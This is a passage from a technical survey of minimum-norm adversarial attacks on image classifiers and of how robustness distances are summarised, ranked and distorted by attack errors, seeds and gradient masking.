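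In *SuperDeepFool* (2023, presented at NeurIPS 2024), Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli found two errors in DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network. Many perturbations still changed the decision when shrunk to about nine-tenths of their length. They also often met the boundary at a slant, whereas a minimal l2 perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle.

SuperDeepFool adds a step to correct the angle. It runs DeepFool until the decision changes, computes the gradient $w$ of the gap at the point reached, and replaces the perturbation $d$ with its projection onto that gradient:

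$$d' = \frac{d \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

If $d'$ no longer changes the decision, the attack runs DeepFool again from there. In the curved example, $w$ is $(-1, -2.75)$ and the new perturbation is $(0.38, 1.05)$, with length 1.12. The loop ends here because this perturbation still changes the decision. Its direction is now almost right, but it overshoots the boundary, which is only 0.86 away along that direction.

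The extra step takes little computation. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried projecting more often, which worked less well. They suggest that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary, but they call this explanation speculative.

The smallest l2 perturbation always meets the boundary at a right angle, but a right angle does not prove that an attack has found the smallest perturbation. The perturbation to the local minimum at $(0.72, -1.13)$ also meets the boundary at a right angle.

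### Adding a penalty for size

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the search into the minimisation of a single sum. In l2, it minimises

$$\|d\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(g(x+d),\, 0\big),$$

where $g$ is the score gap still to be closed and $c$ is a positive constant. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second one vanishes once the decision changes. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar sum, with cross-entropy as the second term.

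The linear example shows the effect of $c$. A perturbation of length $t$ in the best direction reduces the score to $5 - 5t$, so up to the boundary at $t = 1$, the attack minimises $t^2 + c(5 - 5t)$. With $c = 0.2$, the minimum is at $t = 0.5$, where the score is still 2.5 and the decision has not changed. With $c = 0.4$ or more, the minimum is at the boundary.

In this example, a very large $c$ would do no harm if the minimisation were exact. On a deep network, gradient descent only approximates the minimum, and Carlini and Wagner observed that a large $c$ makes its first steps greedy. The steps follow whichever direction closes the gap fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search ends at a needlessly large perturbation. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still changes the decision. In tests on handwritten digits, this choice came within 5 percent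 of the result for the best $c$ in 70 percent of cases, and within 30 percent in 98 percent.

No single constant works for every image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best values on handwritten digits ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. The attack must therefore repeat the search for each image and run a separate gradient descent for each value it tries. In the paper's tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images.

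Carlini and Wagner compared seven formulas for the second term and found that the worst, cross-entropy, produced perturbations three times as large as the best. The gap between logits was among the best. To keep pixels in their valid range, they wrote each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(v)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over $v$. They also started from several random points near the image to lower the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum.

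Each pixel in a stored image can take only 256 values, and rounding an attack's output to those values can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the rounded image still changes the classifier's decision.

The l-infinity norm needs a different form of penalty because its gradient affects only the largest change. If two features have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, gradient descent lowers the first while the second grows, and then the roles reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack brings all changes below it.

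### Adjusting the radius during the search

Rony and colleagues removed the constant altogether. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps a current radius $\varepsilon$ and changes it after each step according to one yes-or-no test:

1. If the current point changes the decision, multiply $\varepsilon$ by $1 - \gamma$. If not, multiply it by $1 + \gamma$.
2. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
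3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

The gradient steps turn the perturbation towards a more effective direction, and the yes-or-no test sets its length. Each gradient step has a fixed length because the cross-entropy gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude on the way to the boundary.

When the perturbation and the gradient point the same way, only the radius changes. In the linear example, take $\gamma = 0.05$ and a starting radius of 1. The first radius is 1.05, which changes the decision. The next is $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, which does not, and the third is 1.047. Each pair of moves multiplies the radius by $1 - \gamma^2 = 0.9975$, so the successful radii slowly approach the true distance of 1. After 19 pairs, the attack has found a perturbation of length 1.001, within about 0.1 percent of the true distance,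 even though each step changes the radius by 5 percent. DDN took under 10 minutes on the 1,000 ImageNet images that had taken the Carlini-Wagner attack over 35 hours.

DDN works only in l2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) argues that rescaling every perturbation to a fixed length, as DDN does, restricts the search too much in other norms, especially those that favour sparse changes. The paper's attack, FMN, handles l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity. It projects only perturbations that exceed the radius and leaves smaller ones unchanged. In l0, the radius is a number of features, so projecting means keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero.

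FMN also chooses its first radius from the network. Until it has found an adversarial example, it sets

$$\varepsilon = \|d\|_p + \frac{g(x+d)}{\|\nabla g(x+d)\|_q},$$

where $q$ belongs to the dual norm. The second term is the linear distance formula applied at the current point. In the curved example, it gives 1.24 at the start, the same as DeepFool's first step. DeepFool would end there, but FMN treats the value as a radius to reduce. After the first success, it shrinks or expands the radius by a percentage that falls towards zero over the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary. It never sets the radius above the size of its best perturbation after a success.

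On three defended CIFAR-10 models, FMN needed between 7 and 85 forward passes, depending on the model and norm, to get within 10 percent of the result it reached after 1,000. Fast convergence doesn't guarantee that an attack has found the smallest perturbation, since it can settle quickly at a local minimum. On a few robust models, FMN found slightly larger perturbations than rival attacks did, and Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the input were the cause.

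An attack's default settings can also make the perturbation it finds larger than necessary. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) allows FMN's loss, step rule and step-size schedule to be swapped for alternatives. For each combination, it uses Bayesian optimisation to predict from earlier trials which settings will give a small median perturbation, and tries those next. The best settings differ between models, so the tuning has to be repeated for each one, which adds to the computation the attack itself needs.

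In 2026, Scionis and colleagues introduced a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD (APGD). The original APGD, a fixed-budget attack that adapts its step size, is among the strongest in l1 and l-infinity, but it must run again for each budget. The new version needs only one run because it adjusts the radius as it goes. It takes the first radius from the dual-norm formula, then shrinks or expands it as FMN does, changing the step size in proportion. At set checkpoints, it can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example so far.

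### Following the boundary

Other attacks stay near the boundary and move along it towards the original input. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein begins like DeepFool, by linearising the boundary of the class that seems nearest. It then projects two points onto that linearised boundary, the current point $x_i$ and the original input $x$, and combines them:

$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\, P(x_i) + \alpha\, P(x).$$

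Here $P$ maps a point to the nearest point that lies on the linearised boundary and within the pixel limits. The term $P(x)$ pulls the search back towards the original input, whereas DeepFool has no such pull. The weight $\alpha$ is the current point's distance to the linearised boundary divided by the sum of that distance and the original input's distance, up to a cap such as 0.1. The pull is weak when the current point is very close to the boundary, because the linear approximation is only reliable near the current point. FAB also steps slightly past the linearised boundary to make a change of decision more likely.

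Whenever the decision changes, FAB moves the point a tenth of the way back to the original input and continues from there. At the end, it searches the straight line between the best adversarial example and the original input for a closer boundary crossing, which takes three forward passes.

In the curved example, without the extra step past the boundary, FAB's first perturbation has length 1.24, the same as DeepFool's. Moving a tenth of the way back towards the original input shortens it to 1.11. A new linearisation at that point, with $\alpha$ at its cap of 0.1, gives a perturbation of length 0.95 that still changes the decision. Projecting the original input alone would give a length of 0.86, almost exactly the true minimum, so further rounds keep moving the point in the right direction.

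Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all logits by a positive constant leaves FAB's result unchanged, because the gap between logits and the gradient of that gap grow by the same factor. FAB therefore avoids the rounding problem that can stop PGD. However, FAB is slow when there are many classes, because each linearisation needs a gradient for every class. On one CIFAR-10 model, with only ten classes, Pintor and colleagues measured 84 milliseconds per forward pass for FAB in l2 and 25 for FMN.

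*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an input that the classifier already assigns to another class, such as the closest image with a different decision. The attack finds the boundary with a binary search of up to ten steps along the line to the original input, then moves along the boundary. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the move that brings the point closest to the original input while staying on a linear approximation of the boundary, keeping every pixel in its valid range and not exceeding a set length.

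Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary. Some defended networks are nearly flat around the original input, which can stop an attack that starts there. An attack that starts on the far side of the boundary can avoid this region.

The starting point can still determine the result. In the curved example, a walk that starts on the lower arm of the parabola ends at $(0.72, -1.13)$, at a distance of 1.78. One that starts on the upper arm reaches the true minimum distance of 0.86. Pintor and colleagues ran the attack from three starting points for each image and kept the smallest result. This works only if at least one start leads to the part of the boundary closest to the image.

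Brendel and colleagues report that solving the optimisation problem adds little to the attack's running time, but this seems to depend on the norm. When Pintor and colleagues ran the attack and FMN on the same CIFAR-10 model, the attack took about as long per forward pass as FMN in l2 (27 milliseconds against 25), but more than twice as long in l-infinity (61 against 25).

### Minimising the number of changed features

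Gradient descent can't minimize the l0 norm directly. The norm counts the altered features, and altering a feature slightly more or less doesn't change the count, so the slope is zero except where a feature switches between unaltered and altered. Finding the smallest set of features to alter is also NP-hard in general, as Cinà and colleagues note.

The l0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack shrinks the set of changed pixels step by step. It first runs the l2 attack on all pixels. It then finds the pixel whose change contributes least to closing the score gap, restores it, and runs the l2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the l2 attack fails. An earlier attack, JSMA, instead adds pixels until the decision changes. Both attacks are greedy. Removing a pixel early can rule out a smaller combination that includes it, so the final set may not be the smallest possible, even if no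 pixel can be dropped from it.

The σ-zero attack, presented at ICLR in 2025, replaces the count with a smooth function:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(d) = \sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{d_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum and a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91, so both count as nearly one feature. A change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack divides the sum by the number of features, adds a loss that is at least 1 while the decision is correct and zero once it is wrong, and minimises the total. The loss dominates at first, so the attack works towards an error. Once the decision is wrong, only the sum remains, and the attack tries to change fewer features.

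The smooth function gives a hundred changes of 0.01 about the same value as nine full changes, although l0 counts all hundred. After each step, σ-zero therefore sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3 and rises while the decision is wrong, which removes more features from the perturbation. It falls when the decision is correct again, which lets the attack keep smaller changes as it searches for an error. The attack returns the sparsest adversarial example it found. This example can still change more features than necessary, because the smooth problem has local minima and the threshold may remove a small change that a sparser solution needs.

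### When only the decision is visible

An attacker who queries a commercial service may see only a label, with no scores or gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this case and applied it to two commercial models that recognise brands and celebrities. According to the paper, the attacker must be able to query any input and already know one perturbation, however large, that changes the decision. A photograph from another class can provide this perturbation.

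Binary search along the line between the two images then finds a boundary crossing, and ten queries narrow its position to about a thousandth of the line's length. From there, the Boundary Attack tries small random moves along the boundary and towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the decision wrong. The attacker can stop at any time and still have an upper bound on the minimum distance. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, also includes the Pointwise Attack, which uses only decisions to minimise l0.

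Decision-based attacks don't depend on gradients, so hiding gradients doesn't stop them. But each query yields only one label, whereas a backward pass yields a slope for every feature. Brendel and colleagues describe these attacks as fairly reliable but slow. With too few queries, the attack ends with a perturbation much larger than the minimum, and a poor starting image can lead it to the wrong part of the boundary, as with the Brendel-Bethge attack.

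### Costs and typical failures

Published figures for the computation attacks need are hard to compare. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes as queries, while Scionis and colleagues count both forward and backward passes, so 500 steps of a typical attack are 500 queries in the first count and 1,000 in the second. Running times also depend on how many images the software processes at once. The table therefore describes what each attack has to compute.

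| Attack | Norms | Information needed | Cost | Typical reason for too large an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with binary search | Mostly l-infinity and l2 | Gradient of the loss | One full attack per budget | A failed run hides a perturbation that exists |
| DeepFool | l2, extends to l1 and l-infinity | Scores and gradients for all classes | A few rounds | Overshoots and meets the boundary at a slant |
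| SuperDeepFool | l2 | Scores and gradients for all classes | About twice as many gradients as DeepFool | Can stop beyond the boundary or at a local minimum |
| Carlini-Wagner | l0, l2, l-infinity | Scores and gradient | A long descent for each trial constant | Poor choice of constant |
| DDN | l2 | Decision and gradient of the loss | One forward and one backward pass per step | Too few steps, or a local minimum |
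| FMN | l0, l1, l2, l-infinity | Scores and gradient | One forward and one backward pass per step | Flat or noisy gradients near the input, untuned settings |
| Minimum-norm APGD | l1, l2, l-infinity | Gradient of the loss | One run for all budgets | Misleading gradients, or a local minimum |
| FAB | l1, l2, l-infinity | Scores and gradients for all classes | Grows with the number of classes | Linear approximation fails away from the current point |
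| Brendel-Bethge | l0, l1, l2, l-infinity | Scores, gradient and an adversarial starting point | One gradient and a small optimisation problem per step | Start leads to the wrong part of the boundary |
| σ-zero | l0 | Scores and gradient | One forward and one backward pass per step | Local minimum of the smooth count |
| Boundary Attack | l2 | Decisions and an adversarial starting point | Many queries | Too few queries, or a poor start |

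## How are distances for single inputs combined into one robustness score?

An attack on 1,000 images returns 1,000 distances. To compare classifiers, researchers condense these distances into a single score or a curve. Two reasonable summaries of the same distances can rank two classifiers in opposite orders, even when every distance is exact, so a better attack would not always remove the disagreement.

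### Means, quantiles and curves

The most direct summary is the mean. Etmann and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as the expected minimum distance over the data distribution, which the mean over a test set estimates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the l2 norm of its input before averaging. Over $N$ inputs, DeepFool's average robustness is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\rho(x_i)}{\|x_i\|_2}.$$

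The median is the middle distance when all the distances are sorted, so a few extreme values affect it much less than they affect the mean.

Robust accuracy needs a perturbation size $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. It is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than $\varepsilon$, and plotting it for every $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness-perturbation curve:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\rho(x_i) > \varepsilon].$$

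The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Distances here use the true label, so a misclassified input has a distance of zero. The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and drops by $1/N$ at each correctly classified input's distance.

One can also fix the share of inputs that fail and look up the perturbation size. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose using a low quantile of the distances, such as the 5 percent quantile, which is the size at which 5 percent of the correctly classified inputs have failed. Gerlach and colleagues use the 10 percent quantile in the same way to choose a perturbation size for each dataset. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that practitioners can more easily say what error rate they tolerate than what perturbation size matters. That seems right for quality control, but a tolerated error rate doesn't show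 whether the resulting size is large enough to stop a real attacker.

### The area under the curve

For a single input with a distance of 0.6, the curve is a step. It equals 1 up to 0.6 and 0 afterwards, so the area under it is 0.6. The curve for a whole dataset is the average of such steps, and its area is therefore the mean distance:

$$\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(x_i).$$

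The identity holds only if misclassified inputs stay in the average as zeros.

Stopping the area at a largest size $E$ caps the distances. An input that withstands every perturbation up to $E$ contributes exactly $E$, however much further away its decision boundary lies:

$$\int_0^{E} R(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(\rho(x_i), E).$$

Dividing this area by $E$ gives the average robust accuracy over all sizes from 0 to $E$.

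Leaving out large distances can lower the score when a classifier becomes more robust, but capping them avoids this. Kielhöfer and colleagues describe an older measure, adversarial severity, which averages only the distances below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two inputs with distances of 0.1 and 0.4 give a severity of 0.25. If the second distance rises to 0.6, that input is excluded and the severity falls to 0.1. The mean with distances capped at 0.5 rises from 0.25 to 0.3.

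### Two models and opposite rankings

Suppose two models classify the same five inputs correctly. Model A has distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.2. Model B has a distance of 0.6 on every input.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (whole area) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Median distance | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Robust accuracy at size 0.5 | 20% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at size 1 | 20% | 0% |
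| Area up to size 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

A has the higher mean because of a single input. B has the higher median because it withstands larger perturbations on the other four. The curves cross at 0.6, so the ranking by robust accuracy depends on whether the chosen size is above or below 0.6. By area, B leads for any cut-off between 0.2 and 2.2, and A leads beyond 2.2.

All of these figures are correct. If attackers cannot make perturbations larger than 0.5, B is clearly the better choice and A's distance of 3.2 is irrelevant. At a size of 1, both models are weak, and A leads by one input in five.

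The summaries can disagree in this way only if the curves cross. When one model's curve lies above another's at every size, that model also has the larger mean and at least as large a median. Scionis and colleagues show such a pair in l-infinity on CIFAR-10, where the curve of a model trained against l-infinity perturbations lies above that of a model trained on three norms at once. They point out that an evaluator can reject a weak candidate early in such cases. If a quick attack already puts the candidate's curve below an established model's, the evaluator can stop, because more computation can only lower the candidate's curve further. However, the established model's curve is also an estimate, and a stronger attack could lower it too.

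### Errors that distort an average

Model A leads on the mean only if the 3.2 is correct. If the attack found a distant part of the boundary and the true distance is 0.3, A's true mean is 0.22 and B leads on every summary in the table except robust accuracy at size 1, where both models score 0 percent. One bad search out of five would have reversed the ranking by the mean. Etmann and colleagues reported medians because their distances contained outliers, especially from a simple attack that searches along a single gradient direction.

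An attack may also find nothing at all, and the evaluator then has to decide what to record. Suppose this happens on A's fifth input:

- An infinite distance makes the mean infinite.
- Leaving the input out lowers the mean from 0.8 to 0.2, because the attack failed on the most robust input.
- Recording the largest size tried, say 1, gives a mean of 0.36.

The median is 0.2 in all three cases. It is stable as long as failures are rare, but it can be too large if an attack overestimates most distances. For example, if every distance is 20 percent too large, the median is also 20 percent too large.

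Dropping misclassified inputs from the mean causes a different bias, because a classifier can then appear more robust by getting its most fragile inputs wrong. Suppose a classifier gets three of four inputs right, with distances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It gets the fourth wrong, and a perturbation of 0.2 would change that prediction. The mean is 0.45 if the fourth input counts as zero, 0.5 if it counts as 0.2, and 0.6 if the evaluator drops it. If the classifier misclassified the first input as well, dropping both errors would raise the mean to 0.7, while counting them as zeros would lower it to 0.35.

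Dropping errors also means that each classifier is scored on a different set of inputs. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, tested networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the training data and 1,000 from the test data. One network misclassified 4 training digits and 25 test digits, and another misclassified 71 and 65. Their reported robust accuracies at an l-infinity size of 0.012 are 94.8 percent and 93.9 percent. The second network's robust accuracy is higher than its ordinary accuracy on either sample, so it must exclude the misclassified digits. Counting them as failures widens the gap between the networks from 0.9 points to more than 4.

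Dividing each distance by the norm of its input gives dark images more weight, which can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a dark image has norm 10 and a bright one has norm 40. One classifier has a distance of 0.4 on both, and another has 0.2 on the dark image and 0.8 on the bright one. The second has the larger mean distance, 0.5 against 0.4, but the first has the larger mean ratio, 0.025 against 0.02. The division makes sense if a perturbation should be judged relative to the brightness of the image. Otherwise, it changes the ranking for a reason that has little to do with the classifiers.

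### How often do real curves cross?

Scionis and colleagues estimated the curves of their 30 defended models from 1,000 images for each model and norm. On CIFAR-10 with l2 perturbations, a model trained only against l-infinity perturbations scores 70.3 percent at the usual budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9 percent for a model trained on three norms. The order reverses at larger budgets. On ImageNet with l-infinity perturbations, one model scores 54.1 percent and another 45.3 percent at the usual budget of 4/255, but the first falls behind at larger budgets.

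To see how much this affects a leaderboard, they ranked the models at ten budgets with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used in public robustness rankings. On CIFAR-10 with l2 perturbations, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. On ImageNet with l-infinity perturbations, all ten models moved by at least two places.

These shifts show that a ranking at one budget isn't a general ranking of robustness. But a small change in robustness can produce a large change in rank. At the usual l2 budget, seven of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 62.2 and 66.7 percent. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so sampling error alone could move a model several places within this group. The reversals in which a model lost a lead of 9 or 11 points are stronger evidence that rankings depend on the budget than the number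 of places moved is.

The ranking also depends on the range of budgets. At very small budgets it mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones almost every model's accuracy under attack is close to zero. Under the l-infinity norm, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reverses beyond the usual budget. Much of the change in ranking under that norm therefore probably comes from smaller budgets, where ordinary accuracy counts for more.

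### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require choosing a budget. For each input, they take the largest distance that any model in their pool achieves. The defense frontier is the curve of an imaginary model that achieves all of these distances. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

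The area identity gives the index a simpler form. The areas extend to the size at which the frontier reaches zero, and no model has a larger distance than that, so there is no capping. Hence

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{mean distance of } f}{\text{mean of the largest distance for each input}}.$$

In the five-input example, the largest distances are 0.6 on four inputs and 3.2 on the fifth, and their mean is 1.12. Model A scores $0.8/1.12 = 0.71$ and model B scores $0.6/1.12 = 0.54$.

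A model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding a third model with a distance of 2 on every input doubles the mean of the largest distances to 2.24, so the scores of A and B halve to 0.36 and 0.27, although neither model has changed. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released a fixed reference pool so that later scores are comparable. A and B stay in the same order because every model's score has the same denominator. As long as the inputs and attacks are fixed, ranking by the index gives the same order as ranking by mean distance.

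The index therefore has the weaknesses of the mean. It ranks A ahead of B although B is more robust on four of the five inputs. It avoids the choice of a single budget by weighting all perturbation sizes equally, including sizes far beyond any realistic attack, and there is no particular reason to think that this weighting suits most applications. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise considering which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

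The index can distinguish models that look similar at a single budget. Two ImageNet models have nearly equal l-infinity robust accuracies at 4/255, 45.3 and 46.1 percent, but their indices are 74.1 and 65.9 percent. The first model has a clearly larger mean distance. In the l2 pair whose curves cross, the model that trails by 11 points at the usual budget has a slightly higher index, 60.4 against 59.5 percent. A gap that small is weak evidence of which model is better overall.

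No model comes close to 100 percent in any norm. The best CIFAR-10 scores are 87.7 percent in l-infinity, about 82 percent in l1 and l2, and 72.2 percent in l0. The frontier takes the best model for each input, so scores this far below 100 percent mean that different models are strongest on different images, most of all under sparse perturbations.

### Variation over inputs and classes

An average doesn't show how distances vary between inputs. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, using a verifier, a program that can prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the decision. They tested 12 small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each correctly classified image, they searched a grid of l-infinity sizes from 0.001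 to 0.399 for the largest one that the verifier could prove safe. Unlike distances from attacks, the results are lower bounds on the true distance, and they are within 0.002 of it except in the 2.6 percent of cases where the verifier ran out of time or memory near the answer.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no conflict with a log-normal distribution, though with at most 100 images per test, it could easily have missed moderate departures. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. The distances themselves have a long tail of large values, so their mean is always above their median. The mean is 13 percent higher than the median if the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 65 percent higher if the standard deviation is 1. Two networks with the same median can therefore have quite different means.

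Assuming that the distances follow a log-normal distribution reduces how many must be computed. Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 distances to identify the more robust of two networks by the 5 percent quantile under this assumption, and at least 200 without assuming any distribution. But Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that the distances for most adversarially trained networks are not log-normal, so the assumption is least safe for the defended models that people most want to compare.

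Curves cross among these small networks too. At a perturbation size of 0.012, one network withstood all perturbations on 100 percent of its training images and another on 93 percent. At 0.04, the second led by 66 to 49 percent. The larger samples of 1,000 digits put these two networks in the same order at each size, but the first network's lead at 0.012 was smaller, at 94.8 to 93.9 percent, and the second's lead at 0.04 was larger, at 71.9 to 40.4 percent. The larger samples also contain equal numbers of each digit, so sample size may not be the only cause of these differences.

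Some images are fragile for almost every network, and others only for some. Bosman, Berger and colleagues compared pairs of networks using rank correlation, which is 1 if the images have the same order by distance for both networks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images, ranging from 0.18 to 0.82, and 0.39 on test images. The curve doesn't show whether networks are fragile on the same images, since two networks with identical curves can be fragile on entirely different ones.

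Robustness also varies between classes. In their study of 1,000-digit samples, Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the distances for the ten digits in three networks and found significant differences between most pairs of digits. One network can be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different one. The distance also depends on the class that the perturbation leads to. For images of a 9, the distances to most of the other digits differed significantly from one another.

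The average distance over a dataset depends on the mix of classes. If one of two classes has a mean distance of 0.05 and the other 0.10, a balanced test set gives 0.075, and a set with four times as many images of the first class gives 0.06. If the average is also taken over several masks, it depends on the mix of masks in the same way.

### Variation between training runs

A published score usually describes one trained network, but training depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on each of two datasets, varying only the seed. They measured each network's certified robustness, the share of 100 test images for which a verifier could prove within five minutes that no l-infinity perturbation up to a given size changes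 the decision.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Mars Frost is a set of images of the Martian surface, which the networks classify by whether they show frost. Accuracy varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 points on Mars Frost, partly because training stopped once a network reached a preset accuracy.

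Le and Cao compare these deviations with the improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness that 11 papers reported without confidence intervals. The comparison is a good reason to ask for results from several seeds, but it doesn't show that the improvements were due to chance. The 11 papers propose ways to improve certified robustness, whereas Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss, and networks trained for robustness may vary less.

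Measuring robustness at a single perturbation size also makes the variation between seeds look larger. On MNIST, mean certified robustness falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 of perturbation size between 0.006 and 0.008. If one seed's distances were all 0.001 larger than another's, its score could be about 30 points higher, although its typical distance would be only about 14 percent larger. Median distances would probably vary much less between seeds, relative to their size, than these percentages suggest. Part of the variation could also come from the verifier, because an image it can't settle in five minutes counts against the network even if the network is robust on that image.

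Training several networks from different seeds and keeping the most robust one helps only if that network is also more robust on new images. To test this, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so some seeds did produce more robust networks. On Mars Frost, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 depending on the perturbation size.

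Chance differences on individual images could explain most of the variation on Mars Frost. If each image's result were random and independent for every seed, the score over 100 images would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The observed deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six Mars Frost sizes tested, so much of the top network's lead there may come from the particular images in the test. The MNIST deviations of 20 points or more are far too large to be explained this way.

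## How close do attacks come to the true minimum?

The reported distances depend on the attack, even when the network and images stay the same. In an early example, the 2015 DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated average robustness, which they defined as the mean l2 size of the perturbation relative to its image, with three attacks: DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method, and the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the L-BFGS optimiser.

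| Network | Images | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | not given | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | not given | 0.047 |

An attack cannot underestimate the minimum, so the smallest figure in each row is the closest to it. L-BFGS gives values 4 to 30 percent above DeepFool's, and the fast gradient sign method gives values 3.5 to 25 times as large as DeepFool's. CaffeNet also appears less robust than GoogLeNet when measured with the fast gradient sign method, but more robust when measured with DeepFool.

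Part of the excess arises because the fast gradient sign method is designed for the l-infinity norm, while the table measures perturbations in l2. For a linear classifier with $n$ features and weight vector $w$, the method's smallest successful perturbation has an l2 norm $\sqrt{n}\,\|w\|_2 / \|w\|_1$ times the true minimum. This factor is only 1.11 for the weights (4, 2, 2, 1), but it approaches $\sqrt{n}$ when a single feature carries nearly all the weight.

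DeepFool also overestimated the minimum perturbation. A year later, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that their l0 and l2 attacks found adversarial examples 2 to 10 times closer to the original inputs than the best earlier attacks did.

### Why failed attacks look like robustness

Some defences make a network's gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary further away, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a defender rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the linear classifier from the earlier examples. The score now changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every input and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

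Rounding, however, moves the decision boundary slightly closer to the input. If the input's features are multiples of 0.1, lowering them by just over 0.75, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15 changes the decision, because rounding lowers them the rest of the way. That perturbation has length 0.91, compared with a minimum of 1 without rounding. The defence has made the classifier less robust, even though a gradient attack finds no adversarial perturbation.

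Defensive distillation, which inflates the logits, had a similar effect on real networks. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95 to 0.5 percent, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* showed that it barely improved robustness. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers also broke seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, in the same year.

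Too few steps or a poor step size can also make an attack miss adversarial perturbations on an undefended network. If PGD starts at the original image and takes ten steps of 0.01, no pixel can change by more than 0.1, so the attack cannot find a perturbation that changes a pixel by 0.15, however large the budget.

Coding errors also tend to raise the estimate. An evaluator may count an input as robust when the attack crashed on it. Cinà and colleagues point out that many implementations return the last point of the search even if an earlier one was closer to the original image. Some errors can lower the estimate, such as accepting pixels outside their valid range, but checking the perturbed image exposes them.

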